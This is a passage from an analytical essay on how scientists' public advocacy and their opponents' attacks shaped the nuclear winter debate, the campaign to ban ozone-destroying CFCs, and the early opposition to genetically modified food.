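Sagan and his colleagues predicted that a 5,000-megaton war would lower average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere to −23°C after three weeks. Temperatures would take three months to rise above freezing, according to a critical summary by the physician Howard Maccabee in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). They also predicted that a war of only 100 megatons would cause two months of freezing temperatures if all the bombs exploded over cities.

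The TTAPS model tracked smoke vertically but not horizontally, and it left out the warming effect of nearby oceans on land. Sagan acknowledged these limits in "Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe", his article in *Foreign Affairs*, where he wrote that atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to a still catastrophic 30°C.

### The campaign

In April 1983, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the findings. That month, the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli. Maccabee reports that the campaign cost $100,000. The firm's chairman later said the campaign had benefited from the American invasion of Grenada. The military restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters came home needing something else to write about.

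Sagan was an ideal spokesman because he had presented *Cosmos*, a hugely popular science television series, and had won a Pulitzer Prize. On 30 October, he announced the findings in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. The cover showed a darkened, snowy Earth and carried the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world, as Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts. In the article, Sagan (1983) cited a World Health Organization estimate that a nuclear war would kill 1.1 billion people outright and seriously injure another 1.1 billion. According to the cover, the long-term consequences could be much worse.

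The conference opened in Washington the next day and included a television link with scientists in Moscow. On 20 November, Sagan joined a televised discussion that followed *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. He compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, one holding 9,000 matches and the other 7,000. The historian Knoblauch (2014) estimates that Sagan warned tens of millions of Americans that night.

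The journal Science published TTAPS on 23 December, along with a paper on the biological effects by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and others. Sagan discussed the policy implications in Foreign Affairs that winter. He proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could trigger a climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, so he called for enormous cuts. He also argued that a country launching a large first strike would be committing suicide, even if its enemy never fired back. In 1984, he and the physicist Edward Teller both testified before Congress.

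Many scientists disliked that the publicity came before the published study. Maccabee wrote that paying for publicity first was more typical of stock-market manipulation than of honest inquiry. This is too harsh, because Science had already accepted the paper and other scientists had examined the findings in April. But anyone who doubted the Parade article had to wait almost eight weeks to see the full calculations in print.

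### How Sagan and his colleagues stressed the worst case

Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988) examined how technical choices in the two Science papers pushed readers towards alarming conclusions. For example, the 100-megaton scenario assumed that 1,000 bombs would burn a vast number of cities of just the right size, but people often took it to mean that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. Martin thought a militarily realistic attack with 100 megatons would burn few cities and probably cause little cooling.

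Ehrlich and his co-authors assumed a 10,000-megaton war, a more severe case than the TTAPS baseline. They raised the possibility of human extinction in their summary and conclusion but did not discuss it in the body of the paper or explain how everyone would die. Martin offered the counterexample of Tasmania, an island in the Southern Hemisphere with plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help its small population through a failed harvest.

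Some of the public statements were stronger than the papers. At the Washington conference, Ehrlich said there was "no need to hang tough, wait for more research, see what happens". Sagan was more careful in Foreign Affairs, where he wrote that "we do not and cannot know that the worst would happen". But in the same article he quoted the biologists' conclusion that human extinction "cannot be excluded", and in a short film he called it "a real possibility".

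Sagan dwelt on extinction because of how many future lives it would prevent. He calculated that about 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity survived for another ten million years. By that measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. This is a good argument for studying even a small risk of extinction, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

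Martin thinks the two sides disagreed about what researchers had to prove. Sagan and his colleagues set out to show that a catastrophe was possible, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both questions are reasonable, but a newspaper reader could easily confuse the answers.

### Who attacked whom

Sagan treated many of his likely critics politely. In his Foreign Affairs article, he thanked Teller, among others, for discussions or reviews of a draft. But he also suggested that most people put nuclear war out of their minds through what psychiatrists call denial, and that policymakers must sometimes be tempted to do the same.

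Sagan's opponents were less restrained. Ross reports that Teller, who had helped develop thermonuclear weapons, called him a "propagandizer". The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. joked that Sagan was so arrogant that people might mistake him for Buckley. George Rathjens of MIT, whom Sagan had also thanked, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject was "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post attacking nuclear-winter research, quotes both Rathjens and Emanuel.

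Teller also had a scientific argument. He did not deny that a nuclear war might cool the climate, but thought there were too many uncertainties to know. He doubted that smoke would stay in the lower atmosphere for weeks or months, because the large amount of water there could wash it out.

In 1986, Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the clearest charge of combative advocacy against the people warning of nuclear winter when he accused them of presenting conjecture as fact for political ends. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, his Wall Street Journal version of the argument, he mocked the theory as dead. He began with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence".

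The TTAPS scientists defended their work in a letter to the newspaper, but they also attacked Seitz's credentials. In a separate, unpublished letter, Turco called him "actually a stock investment consultant" "now dabbling in atmospheric physics" and said he had never been the main author of any peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz held a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time, had a different job at the investment firm and had published peer-reviewed research.

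Seitz's article had faults too. It quoted several eminent scientists disparaging the theory, and Martin wrote to ask them whether the quotations were accurate. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said what Seitz attributed to him. Richard Feynman could not remember. Jonathan Katz confirmed his remark, "humbug". Victor Weisskopf thought he might have called the science "unreliable", but not "terrible".

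The TTAPS scientists had simplified as well. Their letter stated that Kosta Tsipis of MIT flatly denied telling Seitz about a Soviet scientist's criticism of climate models. Tsipis himself said he had described such a criticism, but of simple one-dimensional models. He and Sagan had agreed on a simpler denial because the distinction would be hard to explain to newspaper readers.

### The Marshall Institute

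In 1984, some of Sagan's opponents, a small group of physicists and astronomers led by Robert Jastrow, founded the George C. Marshall Institute. The think tank supported the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a space-based defence of the United States against nuclear missiles. According to Smithsonian magazine, the institute pressed news organisations to "balance" criticism of SDI with favourable views, and later used the same tactic on climate change. *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017) also traces some of the institutions that challenged global warming to sceptics of nuclear winter.

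The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that supporters of SDI attacked Sagan first and then science in general. These attacks look like an organised effort to spread doubt, though nuclear winter was not a settled finding in 1984 and some of the doubts were reasonable.

A gentler campaign probably would not have prevented the Institute's creation either, because nuclear winter threatened its founders' strategy however politely anyone described it. Reagan had announced SDI in March 1983, seven months before the Parade article, and many other scientists opposed the program. Knoblauch, summarising Oreskes and Conway, writes that the founders wanted to counter the arms-control work of the Union of Concerned Scientists, of which Sagan was only one member.

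### From winter to autumn

The first major review was favourable. In December 1984, the National Research Council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and, according to a volume from the National Academies, judged that its baseline estimate was about as likely to understate the effects as to overstate them. When Sagan treated the review as an endorsement of TTAPS, Katz, who had served on the panel, wrote to the New York Times to stress its "very large uncertainties". He wrote that the problem needed more research, not "partisans claiming that it is settled".

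US government analysts were also considering severe cooling. An internal study estimated that a nuclear exchange could cool continental land areas by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive article that the blogger ohomen171 (2024) reposted.

Better models produced milder results. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work on the theory, concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better description. Thompson told CBS that nothing in their simulations led him to think human extinction was a real possibility. Later researchers also rejected or qualified the sharp threshold on which Sagan had based his call for disarmament.

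Thompson and Schneider did not think they had refuted the basic theory. Even autumn-like cooling could ruin harvests if it came during the growing season. Michael MacCracken was a government physicist whose models also predicted less cooling than Sagan's. He told Retro Report, which makes documentaries about past news stories, that the effects on farming would still be huge. He thought the disagreement was about the intensity of the danger, not whether it was real, and that the theory "didn't have to be quite hyped so much".

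The TTAPS scientists published their own reassessment in *Science* in January 1990. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites a New York Times article headlined "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back."

### The Kuwait forecast

A year later, Sagan made a testable prediction. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, and scientists feared that war would set Kuwait's oil wells on fire. On 22 January 1991, when the first wells were burning, Sagan said on ABC's *Nightline* that the effects would be very similar to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption. The eruption caused crop failures in North America and western Europe in 1816, known as the year without a summer. Sagan said that starvation seemed "in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

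Zimmer (1992) explains the reasoning in Discover magazine. The fires would produce less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war. But Turco calculated that a good deal of it could rise almost to the stratosphere, and that new smoke would keep replacing what rain removed. If the smoke cooled the Tibetan plateau even slightly, it might shut off the monsoon rains that hundreds of millions of people depended on.

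Other researchers, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the British Meteorological Office, predicted only small effects on global temperatures, as *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reported in Science. MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible cloud to the pollution on a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

The monsoon did not fail. Kuwait was sometimes much colder than normal, and Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record, but the globe did not cool as it had after Tambora. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and none rose above four.

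Zimmer gives several reasons. Smoke from some wells was white, so the soot was only about half as dark as scientists had expected. It absorbed less sunlight and so rose less. The particles also mixed with water instead of repelling it, so rain probably removed them sooner. Firefighters put out the last of the 650 fires on 6 November, although some early estimates were that the job would take three years.

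The failed forecast exposed weak points in the nuclear-winter calculations, especially about how smoke rises and how quickly rain removes it. It did not refute the theory, because the fires were far smaller than those of a nuclear war and their smoke never rose above the rain clouds. Turco said that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant". But Sagan had relied on the methods and authority of nuclear-winter research to make his forecast, so it was understandable that viewers connected the two.

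The milder forecasts were not perfect either. A Livermore researcher's later simulation showed smoke over parts of India that had received heavy rain, and over Bangladesh when a cyclone struck. He thought it was worth investigating whether the smoke had affected the rainfall.

### What scientists know now

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when several of the scientists who had studied it in the 1980s began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. They found that even these could cause harmful global cooling. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes new modelling in which such a war caused strong cooling for several years and damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia.

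In June 2025, the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that Congress had requested. A committee of scientists reviewed existing research but ran no models of its own, and it did not estimate how cold any particular war would make the planet. The committee found particularly large uncertainties about what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how people would respond. It also warned that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have. The largest scenario it suggested involves 2,000 warheads.

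According to Ross, researchers largely agree that the climate would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they disagree about whether that much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally think severe cooling is likely, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. Sagan's central warning is therefore still plausible, though his claims about a threshold and extinction have much less support.

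Ross sympathises with the civilian scientists. He complains that their counterparts at the weapons laboratories call them "the nuclear winter community", hint that they have political motives, and do not collaborate with them. This is milder than calling someone a propagandizer, but the two groups would learn more from testing each other's models, and the National Academies committee recommended such comparisons. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, an October 2026 announcement for a lecture by Toon, stated that no federal agency had yet developed a research programme.

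The United Nations is also reassessing the danger, for the first time since 1988. Its General Assembly created a panel of 21 experts with the support of 144 countries, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it, according to UNA-UK. The panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, and it was still working when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* appeared in November 2026.

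One of the panel's leaders has already told reporters he hopes it will show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. This is risky to say before the evidence is in. A milder but still serious finding could look like a retreat, and if the panel does reach the conclusion he hopes for, critics can claim that it had decided in advance.

### What the campaign achieved

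The campaign attracted attention, and some US leaders came to accept at least part of the warning. In February 1985, Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it", and he mentioned nuclear winter by name. The following month, NBC reported that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid.

But the Pentagon didn't accept Sagan's remedy. Martin reports that it considered nuclear winter another reason to prevent war by maintaining military strength. The historian Lawrence Badash, whose work Knoblauch describes, concluded that the theory did little to shape policy, and that the Reagan administration used it to argue for deterrence and even SDI. The Australian government likewise argued that since a nuclear winter would affect everyone, Australia had nothing to gain by removing American military bases.

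Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, is more positive. He argues that the theory influenced the debate over nuclear weapons in the United States and resonated in the Soviet Union. The dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his Moscow Trust Group held demonstrations to publicise it, and the Soviet authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". Their refusal to tell the public about nuclear winter strengthened the belief that they did not care about their own people.

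Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation, according to Smithsonian magazine. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, also says Gorbachev has testified that nuclear winter made him more concerned about the arms race.

These remarks are good evidence that the theory reached Gorbachev, but weaker evidence that the publicity campaign did. Soviet researchers had run their own simulations, and Martin writes that some people close to Gorbachev seem to have used nuclear winter to influence Soviet disarmament proposals. Gorbachev also had other reasons to spend less on weapons, including a struggling economy. In 1987, he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate an entire class of nuclear missiles, but it is hard to say how much Sagan contributed to it.

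An earlier warning gives some idea of what might have happened without a campaign. In the mid-1970s, scientists found that a nuclear war could badly damage the ozone layer. They did not run a large media campaign, and Martin reports that the finding received comparatively little coverage. This suggests that Sagan's publicity mattered. However, the peace movement was weak in the 1970s and very strong in 1983, so the nuclear winter warning would probably have attracted more attention anyway.

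Von Hippel, who took the danger seriously, gave the most worrying assessment of the campaign's effect on the public. As the predictions became milder and the headlines faded, he told Retro Report, many people concluded that "this was an exaggerated concern and they didn't have to worry about it". This was his impression rather than a survey result. Another explanation for the public's loss of interest is that the Cold War ended and a large nuclear war seemed much less likely.

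### Tone, overstatement and the failed forecast

There is little sign that the campaigners' rudeness did much harm. The attack on Seitz was unfair, but it came three years into the campaign, after Thompson and Schneider had published their revision. Martin notes that other scientific critics of nuclear winter did not rush to Seitz's defence. Sagan's fame was a bigger problem than his manners. The public tended to associate the theory with him alone, so people who disliked him could more easily dismiss the whole team's work. But his fame also protected his colleagues. When the director of the NASA centre where three of them worked raised objections for fear of angering the Reagan administration, Sagan persuaded him to drop them.

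Overstatement probably did more damage. The change from "nuclear winter" to "nuclear autumn" was a normal scientific correction, and the milder effects could still cause mass starvation. But people who had heard that nuclear war might end the human species could take "severe but survivable" as good news. The name "nuclear winter" made this worse, because anything milder than a winter sounded like a failed prediction. If Sagan had emphasised famine from the start, the 1986 results would have embarrassed him less, and famine was frightening enough to make his case for disarmament.

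The Kuwait forecast came after the revisions and the thaw in the Cold War, so it cannot explain the loss of interest in the 1980s. It may have had a cry-wolf effect by confirming existing doubts, and Zimmer worried that people would start to ignore scientists' warnings about global warming too. No one seems to have measured whether people did. Sagan could have reduced the risk by telling viewers that other research groups expected only local cooling, though he had about two minutes to speak. Turco later complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out".

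## Did confrontation help win the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals?

Governments did far more about the ozone layer than about nuclear winter. In 1974, two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. By 1996, industrialised countries had agreed to stop making the main ones. The chemists campaigned openly for a ban, but most of the insults came from its opponents, so confrontation deserves little of the credit for the ban. However, this problem was also easier to solve than most.

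### How the chemicals destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them because they are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, give the two reactions that follow:

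Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can then react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

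F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, worked this out in late 1973 with Mario Molina, a young researcher in his group. Rowland told his wife that the work was going well but might mean the end of the world. Their paper in Nature the following June was much calmer. They wrote that "important consequences may result". They predicted a loss of 7% to 13% of stratospheric ozone over the next century, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), a Reason article that criticises later ozone warnings.

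### The call for a ban

Hardly anyone noticed the paper at first. In September 1974, Rowland and Molina presented their work at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and said that people should stop releasing CFCs. Rowland and Molina (2001) explain in their joint lecture, *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, that they sought press coverage because it was the way to reach the government. They also testified to Congress and state legislatures with Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Michigan. They had openly become what Pielke calls issue advocates.

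Molina and Rowland seem to have said little about their opponents. Molina recalled thinking that it was "very bad manners" to release such chemicals without knowing what would happen to them. The University of California's *Frank Sherwood Rowland* describes Rowland as calm throughout, but it is a memorial written by his admirers. He was ruder in a 1993 lecture as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Some skeptics still claimed that volcanoes supplied most of the chlorine in the stratosphere, and he blamed such errors partly on "ignorance and arrogance", according to the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The ban was already law by then, so this remark cannot have helped to win it.

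The industry was much more combative. CFC production was worth about $2 billion a year, and the industry estimated that $200 billion of business depended on it. Companies sent teams of scientists to heckle Rowland at conferences and attacked him personally, according to a UCI News profile. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* reports that a senior official at DuPont, the largest manufacturer, called the research "pure science fiction". The trade magazine Aerosol Age accused Rowland and Molina of being KGB agents out to destroy capitalism, according to a New York Times obituary quoted by EDF, an environmental group.

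Some of the industry's questions were reasonable. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) quotes the atmospheric chemist Harold Schiff, who remembered companies objecting that nobody had proved that CFCs reached the stratosphere, split apart there or destroyed ozone. That was true in 1974, and researchers spent the next two years making the measurements. But the industry's campaign was still organised doubt. According to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, a public relations man named Makovsky later explained that its real purpose was to buy time to find another propellant for spray cans.

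### What speaking out cost Rowland

Rowland's colleagues punished him too. Finlayson-Pitts and two co-authors who knew him write that invitations to give seminars dried up for almost a decade and few graduate students or young researchers applied to work with him. According to UCI News, many academics saw him as a reckless self-promoter who endangered the integrity of science. The New Statesman (2012) reports that James Lovelock, the British scientist whose measurements of CFCs in the air had prompted Rowland's research, thought Rowland was going too far and called for a "bit of British caution".

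*Raising the Alarm* (Henderson, 2014) explains why scientists might have felt this way. It studies a group of senior American scientists, including the geophysicist Philip Abelson and the physicist S. Fred Singer, who believed that advocacy threatened the authority of the whole scientific community. They were even harsher about people they called prophets of doom. They wanted scientists to check claims among themselves before the public heard them, and to be open about what they did not know.

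Henderson's examples are other environmental warnings of the period, including one about the ozone layer. Around 1970, some scientists warned that a fleet of supersonic airliners would erode it. Congress cancelled the American programme, and scientists later found that the airliners posed no great danger, according to Reason. Congress and the public still took the warning about CFCs seriously a few years later, although this looks like a case that should have produced a cry-wolf effect.

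Rowland and Molina also met two of the group's demands. They published in a scientific journal before they went to the newspapers, and they corrected themselves in public. In 1976, they realised that they had underestimated the importance of chlorine nitrate, a compound that holds chlorine in a harmless form. They announced this even though keeping quiet would have helped their campaign, and the announcement delayed a nearly finished National Academy of Sciences report on CFCs by about six months.

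The experiments on advocacy suggest the public seldom objects when a scientist recommends a policy. Rowland's fellow chemists did object, although he was polite, so courtesy does not protect a scientist whose colleagues think campaigning is improper. But not all of them rejected him. The National Academy elected him a member in 1978, during his supposed exile, and he and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen. The accounts of his isolation also come mostly from friends, obituaries and his own university, which may have made the story more dramatic.

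### From spray cans to Montreal

American shoppers acted before their government did. Physics Today's *Frank Sherwood Rowland* reports that boycotts made sales of CFC hairspray and deodorant crash long before the United States banned these products in 1978. Buying a roll-on deodorant instead was no great sacrifice. (Manufacturers defended CFCs as very safe to use, and Molina remarked that he had never heard of anyone swallowing a roll-on.)

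By then the National Academy had published its findings in two volumes. Rowland joked that one said "yes" and the other said "but". Still, the reports meant politicians no longer had to rely on the word of three campaigning scientists. The ban mattered internationally because the United States used about half the world's CFCs and put two-thirds of its share in spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans.

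Then progress stopped. Companies sold more CFCs for refrigerators and air conditioners, and the Reagan administration was hostile to environmental regulation. *A warm weather warning* (Ochert, 1999) describes how predictions of ozone loss rose and fell as scientists refined their models, which helped anyone who wanted to stress the uncertainty. By 1984, some models showed total ozone increasing slightly.

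In May 1985, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that about half the ozone over their station was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Scientists later found that clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere provide surfaces on which harmless chlorine compounds turn back into destructive ones. The first measurements of the ozone hole were worse than the original warning, whereas Sagan's critics could point to better models that gave milder results.

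Scientists argued bitterly about the cause of the ozone hole. Chemists tended to blame chlorine, and meteorologists the movement of air. One critic told the Atlantic Monthly that researchers had lost their objectivity because of political and funding pressures. Industry representatives emphasised that the hole might be natural, and in June 1986 one of them told the Senate that further regulation was not justified.

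John Chafee, the Republican senator who held that hearing, emphasized the worst case, saying there was a "very real possibility" that people had irreversibly damaged the atmosphere's ability to support life. But a Democratic colleague remembered his approach as "never strident", and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, considered his work in Congress essential to the treaty. After Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, suggested that people might protect themselves with sunglasses, cartoonists mocked him by drawing elephants, lions and zebras wearing them. The mockery may have embarrassed opponents of a treaty, but American diplomats were already negotiating one.

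On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. On the same day, instruments on a research aircraft over Antarctica measured high levels of chlorine monoxide and showed that two-thirds of the ozone had vanished in just over three weeks. The aircraft's flights convinced almost everyone in the field that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, but the negotiators had reached agreement without the results.

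In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere in winter. Ten days later, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the new evidence mattered more to DuPont than 14 years of argument, although the company also knew the treaty would shrink its market. In 1990, governments agreed to end production of most CFCs by 2000.

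### The Arctic hole that did not appear

On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists called a press conference about the Arctic. They had measured chlorine monoxide at levels comparable to those over Antarctica before the ozone hole forms there. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, they said up to 30% of the ozone over Toronto and Boston might disappear that spring. Environment Canada recommended keeping children indoors until summer, but dropped the advice within a week. Time put the story on its cover and told readers the threat was "here and now".

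Senator Al Gore aimed the warning at President George H. W. Bush by mentioning "the prospect of a hole over Kennebunkport", the Maine town where Bush had a holiday home. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole* reports that the Senate voted 96–0 for a faster phase-out. Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

No hole appeared. Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) explains that the air over the North Pole warmed just in time to prevent what could have been a significant loss. The measurements were real, and NASA had said only that a hole might form. But one NASA scientist told Reason that the agency "really jumped the gun", and another government scientist could not understand why NASA had not explained that recent volcanic eruptions made the year unusual. Reason also suggested that NASA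 had timed the announcement to help its budget request.

The warning probably hastened a decision that was already likely. At a congressional hearing three years after the warning, Singer argued that the faster phase-out rested on nothing more than NASA's press conference. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the international scientific assessments of ozone, replied that media attention was not the main reason and was unlikely to sway the international scientific community. The sequence of events in Washington strongly suggests that the warning had some influence there. But Germany had already promised to stop production by 1995, and other countries agreed to the earlier date in November 1992, long after it was clear that the Arctic hole had not formed.

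Its effect on belief is harder to judge. *The ozone backlash*, a 1993 article in Science, lists prominent people who attacked ozone research, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who called the theory a hoax. But the backlash had already started by 1989, when Singer argued in National Review that volcanoes might supply much of the chlorine. The failed forecast gave such critics a good example, but it did not start the backlash. None of these accounts includes a survey of whether the public lost trust.

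Mocking the warning brought no obvious political reward either. In October 1992, Bush ridiculed Gore, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, as "Ozone Man" (Salon, 2023), though he had brought the ban forward only months before. Bush lost the election, mainly for other reasons.

### The 1995 hearing

After Republicans won control of Congress, Representatives Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to delay or cancel the phase-out. On 20 September 1995, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "Stratospheric Ozone: Myths and Realities". DeLay complained of "Chicken Little approaches to the environment". When a Democrat asked him about the scientific literature, Doolittle said he would not get involved in "peer-review mumbo-jumbo".

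Singer testified that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Sallie Baliunas of the Marshall Institute, the think tank founded by Sagan's opponents, said people had discouraged her from research that might contradict the accepted theory. Her complaint deserved an answer, because a consensus is weaker evidence if dissenters are afraid to do research that might challenge it. Watson answered the more general charge by describing assessments that hundreds of scientists had written and reviewed, including some who began as skeptics.

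The testimony most damaging to the bills came from Kevin Fay, who represented the industry. According to AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), he admitted that in 1980 companies had expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory. Taking part in an international assessment in 1986 had convinced them that continued growth in CFCs could be dangerous. He told the subcommittee that the scientific case for the phase-out was credible.

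The bills never became law, and Rowland and Molina won their Nobel Prize a few weeks after the hearing. The hearing may have encouraged people who already doubted the science, and in October 1997 Popular Science was still asking why the debate was raging, according to UC Irvine Libraries' *Discovery of a Lifetime* (2011).

Democrats on the committee later attacked the skeptics more directly. In a 1996 report on this and other hearings, Representative George Brown criticised professional "skeptics", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science*. A reply published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the report an "unfortunate escalation in name-calling". Brown's criticism came too late to affect the ban, whatever it did to either side's reputation.

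### Recovery and its critics

The ban is working. Governments have cut the production and use of ozone-destroying substances by more than 95%. In January 2023, a UN-backed panel announced that the ozone layer was on track to recover within four decades (Wilson and Vasich, 2023, *How UCI saved the ozone layer*). The recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

The ban's success has not persuaded everyone that the warning was right. In December 2025, the conservative website Townhall quoted an explanation that the Montreal Protocol was driving the recovery, then joked that "the planet just healed itself". It also reproduced a post that used the 1992 story about Kennebunkport to accuse people of "lying for decades". This is an example of the prevention paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original warning look unnecessary. The failed Arctic forecast makes the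 problem worse because critics can cite it as a real false alarm alongside the ozone warning they wrongly call one.

### Why governments acted

CFCs were an unusually easy target. Regulators dealt with only a few large producers, and DuPont alone had about a quarter of the world market, whereas almost everyone burns the fuels that cause climate change. Substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans were available at once. Those for refrigerators took longer, but Fay said in 1995 that companies had developed them quickly enough to allow an earlier phase-out. Companies that had paid for this work also had a commercial reason to want the ban kept, because cheap CFCs would have undercut their new products.

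Rowland gave much of the credit to the Antarctic ozone hole. He told Ochert that campaigners had begun by describing the future, but "suddenly" they were talking about a 50% loss that had already happened. But the hole cannot explain the steps taken before it was reported. The United States had banned CFC spray cans seven years earlier, and governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for the later treaty, two months before Farman's paper appeared.

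Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, stresses the role of formal international assessments. Fay's account of how the industry changed its mind supports his view, and Watson said that Soviet officials also became less skeptical after their scientists took part. Both Fay and Watson had reasons to praise the assessments, since Watson helped run them and Fay could use them to present his members as responsible. Still, people plausibly find a conclusion easier to accept when their own experts helped reach it. Even Singer told Science in 1993 that published data had convinced him that CFCs were the main source of chlorine in the stratosphere, though he still disputed the case for the ban.

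The best evidence that restraint helped is that industry scientists took part in the assessments. They could join because the people running the assessments treated them as colleagues, and they might have stayed away if Watson had called them deniers. But staying out of politics would probably have failed, because almost nobody reacted to the 1974 paper until Rowland and Molina went to the press. *Remembering Sherry Rowland*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that campaigned on the issue, praises him for speaking out when other scientists would have stayed in the laboratory.

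The boycott of spray cans was the most effective form of pressure on companies in the 1970s, but shoppers could switch deodorants without being hostile to DuPont. Gore's remark about Kennebunkport is the personal attack most likely to have helped, since the Senate vote and Bush's decision soon followed. But the senators also had a frightening new measurement to consider, and all 96 who voted, including Bush's allies, supported the faster phase-out.

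## What did the fight over genetically modified food do to each side's credibility?

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food helped keep GM crops out of most of Europe's fields, although scientists have found no good evidence that the food is dangerous to eat. They gave it frightening names, destroyed crops and accused its developers of putting profit before safety. These tactics damaged their credibility with many scientists, but apparently not with the European public. Prominent scientists attacked them in return, but this had little visible effect on policy.

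The people who warned against genetically modified food rejected the scientific consensus on its safety, whereas those who warned about nuclear winter and ozone had respectable science behind them. The case therefore shows how far a weakly supported warning can spread.

### What the consensus covers

To make a GM crop, scientists alter a plant's DNA in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Bt maize, for example, has a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insects. In 2016, the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. A Pew Research Center survey found that 88% of scientists but only 37% of the American public thought GM food was safe to eat.

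This consensus applies to tested crops. In the 1990s, a company abandoned a soybean with a Brazil nut gene after tests showed it could trigger nut allergies.

Evidence about whether GM food is safe to eat doesn't settle other objections to it. The National Academies called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem, and farmers who relied on herbicide-tolerant GM crops had made it worse. Some people object to a few large companies owning the patents on seeds. Someone can think GM maize is harmless to eat and still not want Monsanto, the company that dominated the early market, to control what farmers plant. Campaigners often mixed these objections with health claims, and their critics often answered only the health claims.

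### "Frankenfood" and the raids on fields

Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the New York Times. British newspapers adopted similar language, and in February 1999 the Daily Mirror called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying he ate GM food. Although "Frankenfood" is an insult to the food, it also portrays the scientists as reckless.

In July 1999, Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, led a raid on a field trial of GM maize in Norfolk. He and 27 others argued in court that they were protecting neighbouring land from GM pollen, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. The verdict suggests that the raid did not outrage everyone, though the jurors had to judge a legal defence rather than the campaign.

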